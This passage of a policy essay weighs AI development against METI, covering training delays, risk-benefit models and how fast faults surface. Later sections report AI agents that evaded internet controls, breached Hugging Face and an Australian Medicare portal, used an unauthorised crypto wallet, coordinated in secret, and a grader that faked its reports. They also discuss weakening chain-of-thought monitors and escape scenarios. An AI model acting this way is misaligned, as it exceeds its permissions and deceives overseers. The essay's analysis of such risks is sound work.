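Amodei claims that Anthropic makes other companies safer. In his November essay he calls this a "Race to the Top" and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits do this, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic also induces others to race towards superintelligence, and that it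 could set a good example from second place. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field, and that the approach still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

If Anthropic can influence its rivals by adopting a good practice, it may also be able to influence them by slowing down. The effect of restraint is therefore best seen as indeterminate for AI as well. If one developer holds back, its competitors might slow down too, or its customers and researchers might leave for a less careful company. Because the effect is uncertain, a developer can't excuse itself by saying that restraint would do nothing.

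The blogger Scott Alexander has defended racing as a last resort. In a passage quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), he says he would prefer a mutual pause that includes governments or, failing that, a pause among the companies most concerned about safety. If neither happens, he wants those companies to get as far ahead as they can and use the lead to make their systems safer. Vitalik Buterin, in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), replies that this is effectively the same plan as that of people who openly want to dominate, since both groups accelerate because they consider themselves the good guys. Alexander's ranking is risky because a company can always decide that the better options have failed, especially if it never tried hard to bring them about.

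### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic gave an example of restraint on November 30, 2026, when Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and usually the largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, no particular incident prompted the decision, and the delay will continue if progress by January is unsatisfactory. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to work such as alignment.

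The next day, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published an estimate of the delay's effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that in the group's model the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thought this was slightly too low.

The estimate assumes that Anthropic's research and development continue in the meantime. Researchers can still run experiments, find better training methods and use existing models to help them, so the January training run can benefit from what they learn in the extra weeks.

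Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research ways to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimated the effect of these waits if developers kept to them throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model for a later milestone.

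| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
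| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

The waits have more effect because they slow every round in which one model helps to build the next, while the pretraining delay happens only once. All five figures depend on a single model of how AI will accelerate, and Lifland stresses that his figures for the 60–90-day wait are highly uncertain. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and the figures are still a useful warning that none of these measures would add nearly that much time.

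The estimate therefore suggests that postponing one training run at one company gains the world very little time. It does not support the claim that someone else will build the system anyway, since the effect is small mainly because Anthropic itself keeps working, and it could be just as small if Anthropic had no rivals. The company also wanted more than delay. If it uses the six weeks to protect the model's weights from theft, the benefit could be large even if the model arrives almost on time.

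### What joint action or example could add

If every frontier company copied the six-week delay and continued its research, the gain might still be only a few days. Joint action has more promise because companies that stopped their research together would keep their places in the race, so they could accept stronger measures. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes the intense pressure on companies and countries not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace together.

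Lifland draws a similar conclusion from his group's work. Although he put the effect of Anthropic's delay at 2 to 3 days, he favours much greater restraint. He wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, followed by negotiations for an international slowdown. The pause would partly serve to show China that the United States is serious. If China insisted on racing, he would want development to resume as slowly as possible without losing the race.

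The evidence on whether companies follow each other's example is mixed. After Amodei called for a slowdown in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026). OpenAI delayed the training of its most powerful models that month, but *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) attributes the delay to an internal model that had got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access. On the day of Amodei's November announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing shared safety standards and limits on how intelligent AI may become. According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki,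 has suggested basing common limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

Most of this is talk, and all the companies have continued to develop AI. But it is evidence against the assumption that competitors will ignore restraint. The financial penalty may also be smaller than executives fear. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, though investors may have had other reasons to buy them.

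A company could test its prediction about its rivals without losing much. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that a frontier developer stop work on capabilities, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody else pauses. He acknowledges that the evidence of whether others are following would be ambiguous, and that companies don't usually act on such evidence. The company would still learn more about its rivals than it could by guessing. A METI group has no equivalent test, because it would learn nothing from a year of silence about who has already noticed us.

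## The benefits for which the risk is taken

The world would lose very little by going a year without interstellar messages, but some people could die if a year's delay in better AI held up a drug they needed. An argument for waiting that works against METI may therefore fail against AI. How badly it fails depends on the size of AI's benefits and on whether there is a safer way to get them.

### What a message might bring

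Vakoch told Mounk that METI has the same purpose as SETI, which is to learn whether we are alone and to understand ourselves by comparison with others. Sending a message also tests whether some civilizations will reply to a message but never send the first one, which listening alone can't reveal.

He also hopes for advice. When he asked people around the world what they would say to another civilization, one of the strongest messages was "Please help." A civilization that has survived for thousands or millions of years may know how to avoid ruining its environment or destroying itself in a war. *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Borisenko, 2026) calls contact a cheap protection against the dangers humanity creates for itself, and suggests that aliens might send statistics on how young civilizations usually fail. The proposal assumes that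 nearby civilizations are benevolent, on the grounds that cooperative ones would defend each other against hostile ones. Nobody can check this assumption. The proposal would begin by listening for laser signals from about 1,000 stars.

Some of the hoped-for benefits don't need a reply. Scientific American's *We Should Message Extraterrestrial Civilizations, Not Just Listen for Them* argues that wanting possible neighbours to think well of us would help humanity mature and fight less. But people could get much of this benefit by composing a message together without sending it.

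Knowledge from a reply could help anyone on Earth if the recipient made it public. However, a reply from GJ 273b would take about 25 years, and one from most other targets would take much longer, so many of the people who might benefit are not yet born. A reply may also come too late to help with crises in the next few decades.

Listening for signals could bring many of the same benefits as sending them. Vakoch says that SETI has covered a few tens of thousands of stars and should reach a million within the next decade. He expects that in a couple of hundred years our receivers will be able to pick up leakage as weak as our own from 500 light years away. We could then discover civilizations that never meant to contact us. METI adds a benefit only with civilizations that would answer a message and that we could not otherwise find or learn from. There will probably be fewer of these as receivers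 improve.

Vakoch suspects that bias explains some of the opposition to METI, because people tend to fear losses more than they value gains, and to assume that doing nothing is safer. Mounk answers that caution can be reasonable, and compares METI to eating an unknown berry in a forest, which a starving person should try but someone with enough food should not. He thinks most people's lives are worth living, so a chance to improve them doesn't justify risking all 8 billion. In reply, Vakoch recalls a conference where a speaker made a similar argument, and a woman from a poorer part of the world asked Vakoch whether the speaker had just said that most people live good lives. The two men disagree about how good life is now and how much better it could be, and any judgment about AI's benefits needs estimates of both.

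### What AI already delivers

Some of AI's benefits are easier to measure. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* on a randomized trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists used AI to help them read one group's mammograms, and two radiologists read each mammogram in the other group without it. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with no increase in false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

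The trial doesn't show how many lives this saved. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but chance could explain that difference. Some of the extra cancers radiologists found might never have harmed anyone. Even so, METI's advocates have no comparable evidence of a benefit.

The AI in this trial is a specialised program for reading mammograms, so hospitals could keep using it even if companies stopped building frontier systems. Frontier AI's clearest benefits so far are in office work, especially software. The Stanford economist Charles Jones noted in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that one of Anthropic's models had outperformed every human on the company's two-hour coding exam.

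AI's supporters expect far larger gains. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagines a century of scientific progress in a decade. Others hope that superintelligence will cure every disease, restore old people to youthful health and help governments avoid wars.

Jones thinks growth could eventually become explosive, but that this would happen slowly. Most products depend on a chain of tasks, so automating some of them leaves the others as bottlenecks. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, and he estimates that an infinite amount of it would make Americans only about 2% richer. If he is right, the largest gains could take decades to arrive, which would be too late for many people who are old or ill today.

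### How much risk the benefits could justify

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks what risk of extinction would be worth taking for such gains. A simplified version of his reasoning needs only three quantities. Let V be the value of life as it is, G the gain if AI succeeds, and d the probability that it kills everyone, with death counting as zero. Going ahead is worth (1 − d)(V + G) on average, and holding back is worth V. Going ahead is therefore better only if

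d < G / (V + G).

Jones measures these values in years of consumption. Economists infer the value of a life from what people will pay to avoid small risks. A typical American figure is $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 per remaining year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption (V = 6).

The gain G depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which economists measure by relative risk aversion. If relative risk aversion is 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. A tenfold rise then gives G = ln 10 ≈ 2.3, and the limit on d is 2.3/8.3, or about 28%. If relative risk aversion is 2, the value of a year of life is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's average. A tenfold rise lifts this value from 6 to 6.9,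 so G = 0.9 and the limit is 0.9/6.9, or about 13%. However much consumption rises in this case, G cannot exceed 1.

Jones's own limits come from a fuller model, in which consumption grows by 10% a year with AI and 2% without it. He also considers an AI that cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Relative risk aversion | Simple rule, tenfold consumption | Jones, faster growth | Jones, faster growth and half the death rate |
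|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 in Jones's model) | 28% | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 13% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 7.6% | 1.9% | 26.5% |

The simple rule overstates the case for AI in the lower two rows because it assumes that people would otherwise stay as they are. In the fuller model, ordinary growth would eventually make them rich anyway, so AI adds less. The last column shows why so much of the case for AI rests on medicine. Additional consumption is worth much less to people who already have plenty, but in this model an extra year of healthy life keeps its value.

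The results also depend heavily on numbers nobody knows. In another version of the model, AI poses a risk of extinction every year it runs. With logarithmic utility and a 1% annual risk, the best policy is to run AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a 2% annual risk, the best policy is never to run AI.

The simple rule leaves out future generations. Jones's fuller model includes them but gives them less weight the later they live. If ordinary growth continues, people born centuries from now will be rich even without superintelligence, so they have little to gain from the gamble, but they would never exist if it failed. If relative risk aversion is above 1, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as their weight increases, even if AI brings infinite wealth. Longer lives can reverse this result, because later generations would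 enjoy them too. In one of Jones's examples, where the number of births is fixed and nobody discounts the future, doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50%.

Jones acknowledges two other omissions. The model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people feel that extinction is worse. It also ignores the possibility of waiting until safety research has reduced the risk.

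The rule needs a small change for METI, because most messages will probably have no effect. Let a be the probability that a message brings a great benefit and d the probability that it brings extinction. Sending is worthwhile only if aG > dV, or

a/d > V/G.

The chance that nothing happens does not affect whether the risk is worth taking. With V = 6 and relative risk aversion of 2, a benefit consisting only of wealth would have to be more than six times as likely as extinction. Scientific American calls METI a small bet with a potentially immense payoff, but the bet is good only if the payoff is sufficiently more likely than the disaster, and nobody can say whether it is.

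### Counting the deaths that delay allows

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) presents the case for haste. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped to formulate the unilateralist's curse, had previously emphasised the value of future generations, but here he considers only the interests of people now alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths. Bostrom therefore compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics often do.

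He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that it kills everyone, launching it at once raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

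A patient can also wait for a better surgeon. Suppose that the initial risk is p and that safety research reduces it at a rate r. Let m be the annual death rate now and m₁ the rate after a successful launch. Bostrom's formula for the best waiting time is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m + r) / (m − m₁)].

If the risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of what remains each year, the best wait is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years. If research instead halves the risk each year, the best waits for those starting risks are 2.6 and 3.9 years. Bostrom concludes that developers should often move quickly until they can build such a system and then pause briefly before using it widely, because researchers can learn most about its safety once they have it.

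Some of these waits are probably too short. The model gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which matches an average of 40 remaining years. But only about 0.8% of the world's population, or 62 million people, die each year, because most people are still far from old age. With m = 0.8%, the formula gives a wait of nearly 11 years instead of eight months, or slightly less after accounting for aging. The model also assumes that deaths fall as soon as superintelligence arrives, although new treatments would take time to test and to reach everyone.

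The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, accepts that superintelligence could greatly extend lives but objects that Bostrom's model ignores future people and most of what living people want apart from their own well-being. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000. He adds that Bostrom never mentions consent, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before a launch. Unlike surgery on a consenting patient, launching superintelligence would also endanger healthy people and people who had refused.

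On LessWrong, a commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out if they had. Another commenter defended Bostrom's focus on the living, arguing that people have fewer children than ever and that participants in one study did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked directly. Bostrom replied that he considers the interests of existing people only one part of ethics, but one that deserves separate study.

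The calculation is useful as part of a larger view because it quantifies the harm of delay, but it gives absurd results when used as a complete guide. Bostrom notes that x could also stand for the expected share of people killed. Launching superintelligence would then pass his test even if it were certain to kill 96% of humanity, provided the survivors lived for 1,400 years.

Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, but readers may remember the conclusion better than the caveats. Jack Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, summarised the paper in issue 445 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", though he mentioned in the next line that a pause might make sense near the end.

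### Whether safer AI could bring the same benefits

Supporters of the ban on superintelligence say we can get most of AI's benefits without building it. Hardin quotes the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, who wants companies to "rapidly develop powerful AI tools that help cure diseases" and calls superintelligent machines "completely unnecessary". The historian Yuval Noah Harari says much the same. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) lists a focus on narrow AI, such as systems for medical research, among possible ways to reduce the danger.

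If safer tools could provide many of the same benefits, building superintelligence would justify much less risk, because only its additional gain counts. Suppose that these tools would raise consumption to five times today's level and superintelligence would raise it to ten times. With relative risk aversion of 2, the tools alone raise the value of a year of life from 6 to 6.8, and superintelligence adds only 0.1. The acceptable risk falls from 13% to 0.1/6.9, or about 1.4%. With logarithmic utility, it falls from 28% to about 8%.

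Safer medical AI would also reduce the harm from delaying superintelligence. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that would slow age-related decline by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, when it would be much safer, since most people alive today could still expect to benefit. He thinks such a breakthrough is unlikely soon, partly because clinical trials take years. But trials would delay a superintelligence's treatments too, unless it found a faster way to test them.

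The mammography trial supports this objection, since a program with a single job produced the benefit. It is weaker evidence about ageing, which may involve too many connected processes for anything but a very capable general system to master. Some useful tools may come from the same research that leads to superintelligence. A company that builds a system to run a drug laboratory has to teach it to plan and to correct its own mistakes, and those abilities are useful for almost anything else. Safer AI can probably deliver a large part of the benefits, but nobody knows whether it can deliver the extreme life extension that Bostrom's highest limits depend on.

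### Who gains and who bears the risk

Some people may gain nothing from AI even if the average gain is positive. Under the simple rule, a person with G = 0 should accept no risk, however much AI enriches everyone else.

Poor people have the most to gain from a large rise in income. With relative risk aversion of 2, a person who consumes half as much as the average American has V = 2.5 and would accept a risk of up to 26% for a tenfold rise. A person who consumes four times the average has V = 27 and would accept at most 3%. Bostrom likewise argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose or less time to wait.

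This is a serious answer to comfortable people who want to halt AI on everyone's behalf, much like the remark Vakoch heard at the conference. But the argument holds only if the gains reach the poor, and nobody has promised them a share. Jones expects that an economy transformed by AI would have an enormous amount to redistribute, and notes that rich countries already redistribute a lot. But they do so mostly among their own citizens, while people in every country bear the risk of extinction.

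The people who decide may also accept more risk than those they decide for. In an article from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, Jones points out that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person. They can also expect large profits, and the companies don't bear the full consequences of the danger they create for others.

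METI has a milder form of this problem. Senders have no special claim to the knowledge in a reply, but they get the satisfaction and perhaps the fame of having sent the message, long before anyone learns whether sending it was wise.

### Whether using AI amounts to consent

The huge number of people who choose to use AI companies' products shows that people value the products. It doesn't show, as a defender of the companies might argue, that the public has accepted the risks of AI development in exchange. A customer who pays for help with a spreadsheet agrees to a price and some terms of service, and may know nothing about the system that the company will train next.

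People cannot escape the risk by refusing to use AI. Some also have little choice about using it, because their employer requires it or their hospital has adopted it.

A better argument appeals to fairness. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that people who benefit from a cooperative scheme owe a share of its burdens, even if they never formally agreed to them. Robert Nozick objected that nobody can create such a debt by giving people benefits they didn't ask for. Many AI users did ask for the benefits, so they may owe something, such as fair payment or some tolerance of new data centres. But it's hard to see how that debt could include letting the company endanger their children, particularly when the product they use would work just as well if the company never built a more dangerous successor.

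Users help pay for that successor, which may give them some responsibility for it, but paying for something unknowingly is different from agreeing to it. Polls suggest that many Americans use AI and also want its development to slow down, and they can consistently do both.

### What waiting should achieve

The benefits of AI count most against the argument that all frontier AI should wait for wide agreement. METI's critics can ask for an open-ended delay because listening continues in the meantime and nobody is known to suffer from the lack of messages. Delaying every new AI system in the same way could hold back useful medicine and science, including advances from systems that carry almost no risk of extinction.

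Superintelligence differs because the possible losses are much larger. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so each percentage point of risk means 80 million expected deaths. A year's delay would allow at most about 62 million deaths that superintelligence might have prevented, and probably far fewer, because its treatments would take time to spread. A delay that reduces the risk by one percentage point for each year it lasts therefore prevents more expected deaths than it allows, even without counting future generations.

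Whether a year of waiting would achieve that depends on how people use the year. Jones calculates that someone who values their life at $10 million should be willing to pay $100,000 to remove a 1% risk of death, which is more than a year's output per person. In 65% of his simulations, the best policy was to spend at least 1% of national income on reducing AI's risk, even though he gave no weight to future generations. In a third of them, the best policy was to spend nothing, because the risk was too small or spending reduced it too little. Even if AI's benefits justify some danger, they don't justify a developer skipping inexpensive precautions that would reduce it.

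## How quickly consequences appear and whether they can be undone

Waiting is more useful if people learn something in the meantime, and one of the best ways to learn is to see the results of earlier acts. METI senders must wait decades for those results, while AI developers often see them within months. Faster feedback could make AI the safer case, because developers can correct small mistakes before making a large one. This works only if the small mistakes come first and resemble the large one, and some mistakes can't be corrected once they are made.

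### The timetable of a message

A radio message takes a year to travel each light year, and a reply takes at least as long to come back. Centauri Dreams puts GJ 273b at 12.4 light years from Earth, so the message METI International sent there in October 2017 will arrive in early 2030, and the earliest possible reply would reach us in 2042. If any inhabitants instead sent a spacecraft at a fifth of the speed of light, it would take 62 years and arrive in about 2092.

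Most other messages have longer to travel. The same arithmetic gives these dates for five transmissions:

| Transmission | Sent | Distance in light years | Arrival | Earliest radio reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arecibo message | 1974 | 25,000 | About the year 27,000 | About the year 52,000 |
| Cosmic Call 1, signal to the star Gliese 777 | 1999 | About 52 | 2051 | About 2103 |
| Doritos advertisement | 2008 | About 40 | About 2048 | About 2088 |
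| Lone Signal | 2013 | 17.6 | 2031 | 2048 |
| Message to GJ 273b | 2017 | 12.4 | 2030 | 2042 |

None of the signals in the table has arrived yet, so none of the senders could learn from the results of earlier transmissions. *Speaking Out to Outer Space* (Zapp, 2023), a sociological study of 14 messages sent between 1962 and 2018, therefore treats METI as one-way communication with no direct feedback.

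People may not learn much in 2042 either. If no reply comes, GJ 273b could be uninhabited, nobody there may have been listening, or the signal may have been too faint, as Benford calculated. Somebody could also have heard it and decided not to answer. A hostile civilization would have no reason to announce itself, so silence would look the same whether the message had done nothing or had put Earth in danger. The next sender would learn little about the inhabitants of a different star system even from a friendly reply.

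Few senders will be alive to answer for the result. Sagan died in 1996 and Drake in 2022, by which time their message had covered less than 0.2% of the distance to M13. Zapp uses the sociologist Ulrich Beck's phrase "organized irresponsibility" for a situation in which many people add to a risk and nobody takes responsibility for it. METI International's senders may live to see the result because they chose a nearby star. A sender who was 50 in 2017 would be 75 when a reply could arrive. That choice also invites suspicion about motives, and one reader of Centauri Dreams urged METI enthusiasts to ask themselves whether their timetable came from a wish to benefit humanity or from their own mortality.

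### Faults that appear within months

AI developers can find out about a fault quickly. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, and withdrew it three days later, according to FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025). Some of the company's testers had noticed a problem before the release, but users' complaints and the change in the model's behaviour soon became obvious.

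More serious faults have taken longer to become known. Many of them involve agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, using software and often the internet. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents and other models misbehaving by October 16, 2026. The cases ran from January to October 6, but most happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. In one case, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first refused it access. In another, a model paid for something with cryptocurrency from a wallet that its testers had not given it. Both models wrote down doubts about whether the act was ethical before going ahead.

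The best-documented case is the breach of an Australian government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. On June 19, Australian time, an agent that OpenAI was using internally to research medical spending broke into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of billions of past runs. The company emailed the responsible agency on September 10, but the message went unnoticed for almost 36 hours in an inbox meant for tips from the public. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

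The prime minister's office heard about the breach 92 days after it happened, and OpenAI accounts for 83 of those days. This is very fast by the standards of METI, but much too slow for a government that might have had to protect patients. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information, so the delay probably did little harm this time.

The public may never hear of some faults. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover events like these. OpenAI published its list voluntarily, and other developers may have similar undisclosed cases. The nineteen cases on OpenAI's list are therefore a minimum, and the count is weak evidence of whether its systems behave worse than other developers' systems.

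### What people changed afterwards

An incident in July 2026 led to most of the corrections. During tests of their hacking ability, several OpenAI models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls it a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

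OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and paused part of the training of its newest models. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in late August. The company also cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended automatic monitoring to runs it had not previously monitored. Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts must now stop the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would track, investigate and disclose such behaviour.

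The investigation also found a cause that engineers could work on. The agents' training had given them little reason to give up, so they kept trying increasingly risky methods. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other on an improvised message board during the incident. OpenAI is now expanding the use of automated graders that reward a model for recognising that a task is broken or impossible and stopping safely.

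According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review. One was to consider making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps against harmful conduct by its AI. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the direct effects of the breach were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". His government plans a regulator that could fine developers, and ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) adds that the new standards would require developers to report misaligned behaviour quickly. OpenAI apologised for the breach and its slow response.

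The problem continued after these corrections. In the October 6 incident, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings. This is worrying because the model is meant to catch faults in others. But the case became public within ten days, whereas the June cases had taken months, which suggests that detection had improved.

Mistakes in METI can't be investigated and repaired in this way. If the message to GJ 273b contains a mistake, its senders might learn of it in 2042, and anyone who copied their method in the meantime would have repeated it.

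### What can be taken back

Critics of METI and of AI both call the dangers irreversible, but the word covers several situations. Some acts can't be undone but do no harm, such as sending a message that nobody hears. Others are easy to stop, but by then may have done permanent harm.

A radio signal belongs to the first group. Nothing can overtake it, so a sender who regrets a message can only send another one after it. If METI International had sent a retraction in October 2026, it would reach GJ 273b in early 2039, nine years after the original, and would be one more signal for somebody to notice. The sender can stop transmitting at any time, however, which limits how many signals can't be recalled.

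A developer can withdraw a hosted model because it runs on computers the developer controls. OpenAI did this with its ChatGPT update, and did something similar when it quarantined the weights of the model behind the July incident. Withdrawal prevents further harm from that model but doesn't undo the harm already done. OpenAI could stop the agent that took the Australian data, but this didn't make the data private again. Withdrawal also becomes harder as more people rely on the product, because a hospital or bank that has built its work around a model can't replace it quickly.

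Published weights can't be withdrawn, for the reasons given in the discussion of open-weight models. Developers also can't correct the copies that others have downloaded. When OpenAI changes how it trains or monitors a hosted model, every customer gets the change. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but the old one stays on thousands of computers, and the people who most want to exploit its faults have the least reason to replace it. Stolen weights can't be withdrawn or corrected either, so the advantage of hosting a model depends on how well the company protects its weights.

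Loss of control is worse because it could remove people's ability to correct anything that goes wrong. To withdraw a model, someone must notice the fault, have access to the computers, and have both the authority and the will to shut them down. A superintelligence with its own aims might prevent any of these. Poison spilled into a river can also do permanent damage, but the people living beside it can still respond, at least by closing the factory.

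### AI's point of no return

An interstellar message cannot be recalled once the transmitter sends it, and the sender's records show when that happened, but its consequences may remain unknown for decades. With AI, by contrast, people can often see what a system has done but would find it hard to say which step could not be reversed.

One possible point of no return is when a misaligned system has copies running on computers its developer doesn't control. Deleting the original would no longer stop it. But the system would still depend on people to run power stations, make chips and do repairs. Until machines could do that work, governments could probably still stop it, at great cost.

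The choice could also disappear earlier, without any AI escaping. If armies, banks and electricity grids came to depend on AI that nobody fully understood, a government might have the legal right and the technical ability to switch it off, but not dare to. No single decision would have taken the choice away, and each step towards dependence might have looked sensible to the people who took it.

The events before the July breach are reason to doubt that anyone would recognise the critical moment. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised another alert on June 27, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). When the company began a formal response on July 5, the people leading it did not understand the significance of what their colleagues had seen. They repaired the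 affected system and restarted the tests, and within a week the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

Familiarity with misalignment may be part of the problem. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reported that, after a journalist revealed another incident, involving a wiki, OpenAI said it had considered this "an instance of misalignment similar to the ones we'd shared". That judgment may have been reasonable, but if each incident is only slightly worse than the last, a company can keep grouping new incidents with old ones until it is too late to treat any of them as an emergency. On his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing internal use of a model so it could build new safeguards, but complained that people have come to expect misaligned models and respond only when the misalignment interferes with a product.

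Better monitoring could help. OpenAI found that the monitors it had in use by August would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A day is long enough to stop a test. However, OpenAI had improved those monitors with hindsight, so they may do less well against new kinds of misbehaviour. They also depend on a model's written reasoning (its chain of thought). Fortune reported that when OpenAI evaluated its next model, Astra, it found that this reasoning had become substantially less revealing about possible misbehaviour.

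### Whether small failures resemble large ones

Supporters of gradual release argue that developers should release each system while it is still too weak to cause a catastrophe, and fix what goes wrong before building the next. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Sheahan (2026) says that laboratory testing misses some failures, which appear only across the full range of real use. A developer that kept its systems secret until they seemed perfect would miss those failures, which might then all appear at once in a much stronger system.

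Aviation is a good precedent for learning from failures. Investigators study accidents and near misses, and their findings make later flights safer because the same laws of physics apply to every aircraft. The July incident offered a somewhat similar chance to learn. The AI systems cheated, persisted recklessly and coordinated in secret, as people who fear superintelligence had long predicted, but humans could still shut them down. The investigation also showed that ordinary safeguards matter. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its public product, the models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases.

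Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the opposing case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide AI development into the time before a system could overpower humanity and the time after. Developers can survive mistakes in the earlier period and learn from them, but they must then apply the lessons to a system in the later period, and nobody gets another try if the lessons don't fit. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground for years but cannot retrieve for repairs after launch.

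Lessons from weak AI systems might not apply to stronger ones because the two face different choices. A weak system has no realistic chance of taking control, so its obedience is poor evidence of what a stronger system would do if it had a good chance of succeeding. A system that can tell when people are testing it might also behave well for as long as that serves its aims.

Training meant to correct an AI system can even reinforce bad behaviour. Developers train systems by rewarding results, which can include results obtained by cheating. Bengio, in a passage quoted by Forlini, thinks OpenAI's agents became more likely to cheat because a scoring program that "does not see the cheating" still rewards the result. If developers punish only the misbehaviour they can see, the faults that remain may be the ones they can't see.

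A simple calculation shows how much depends on resemblance. Suppose that failures of a certain kind happen at random, and that small ones are k times as common as large ones. The chance that at least one small failure comes before the first large one is

k / (k + 1),

or 99% if k is 99. Now suppose that a share q of large failures has no smaller version, because only a very capable system could produce them. The chance of a warning becomes

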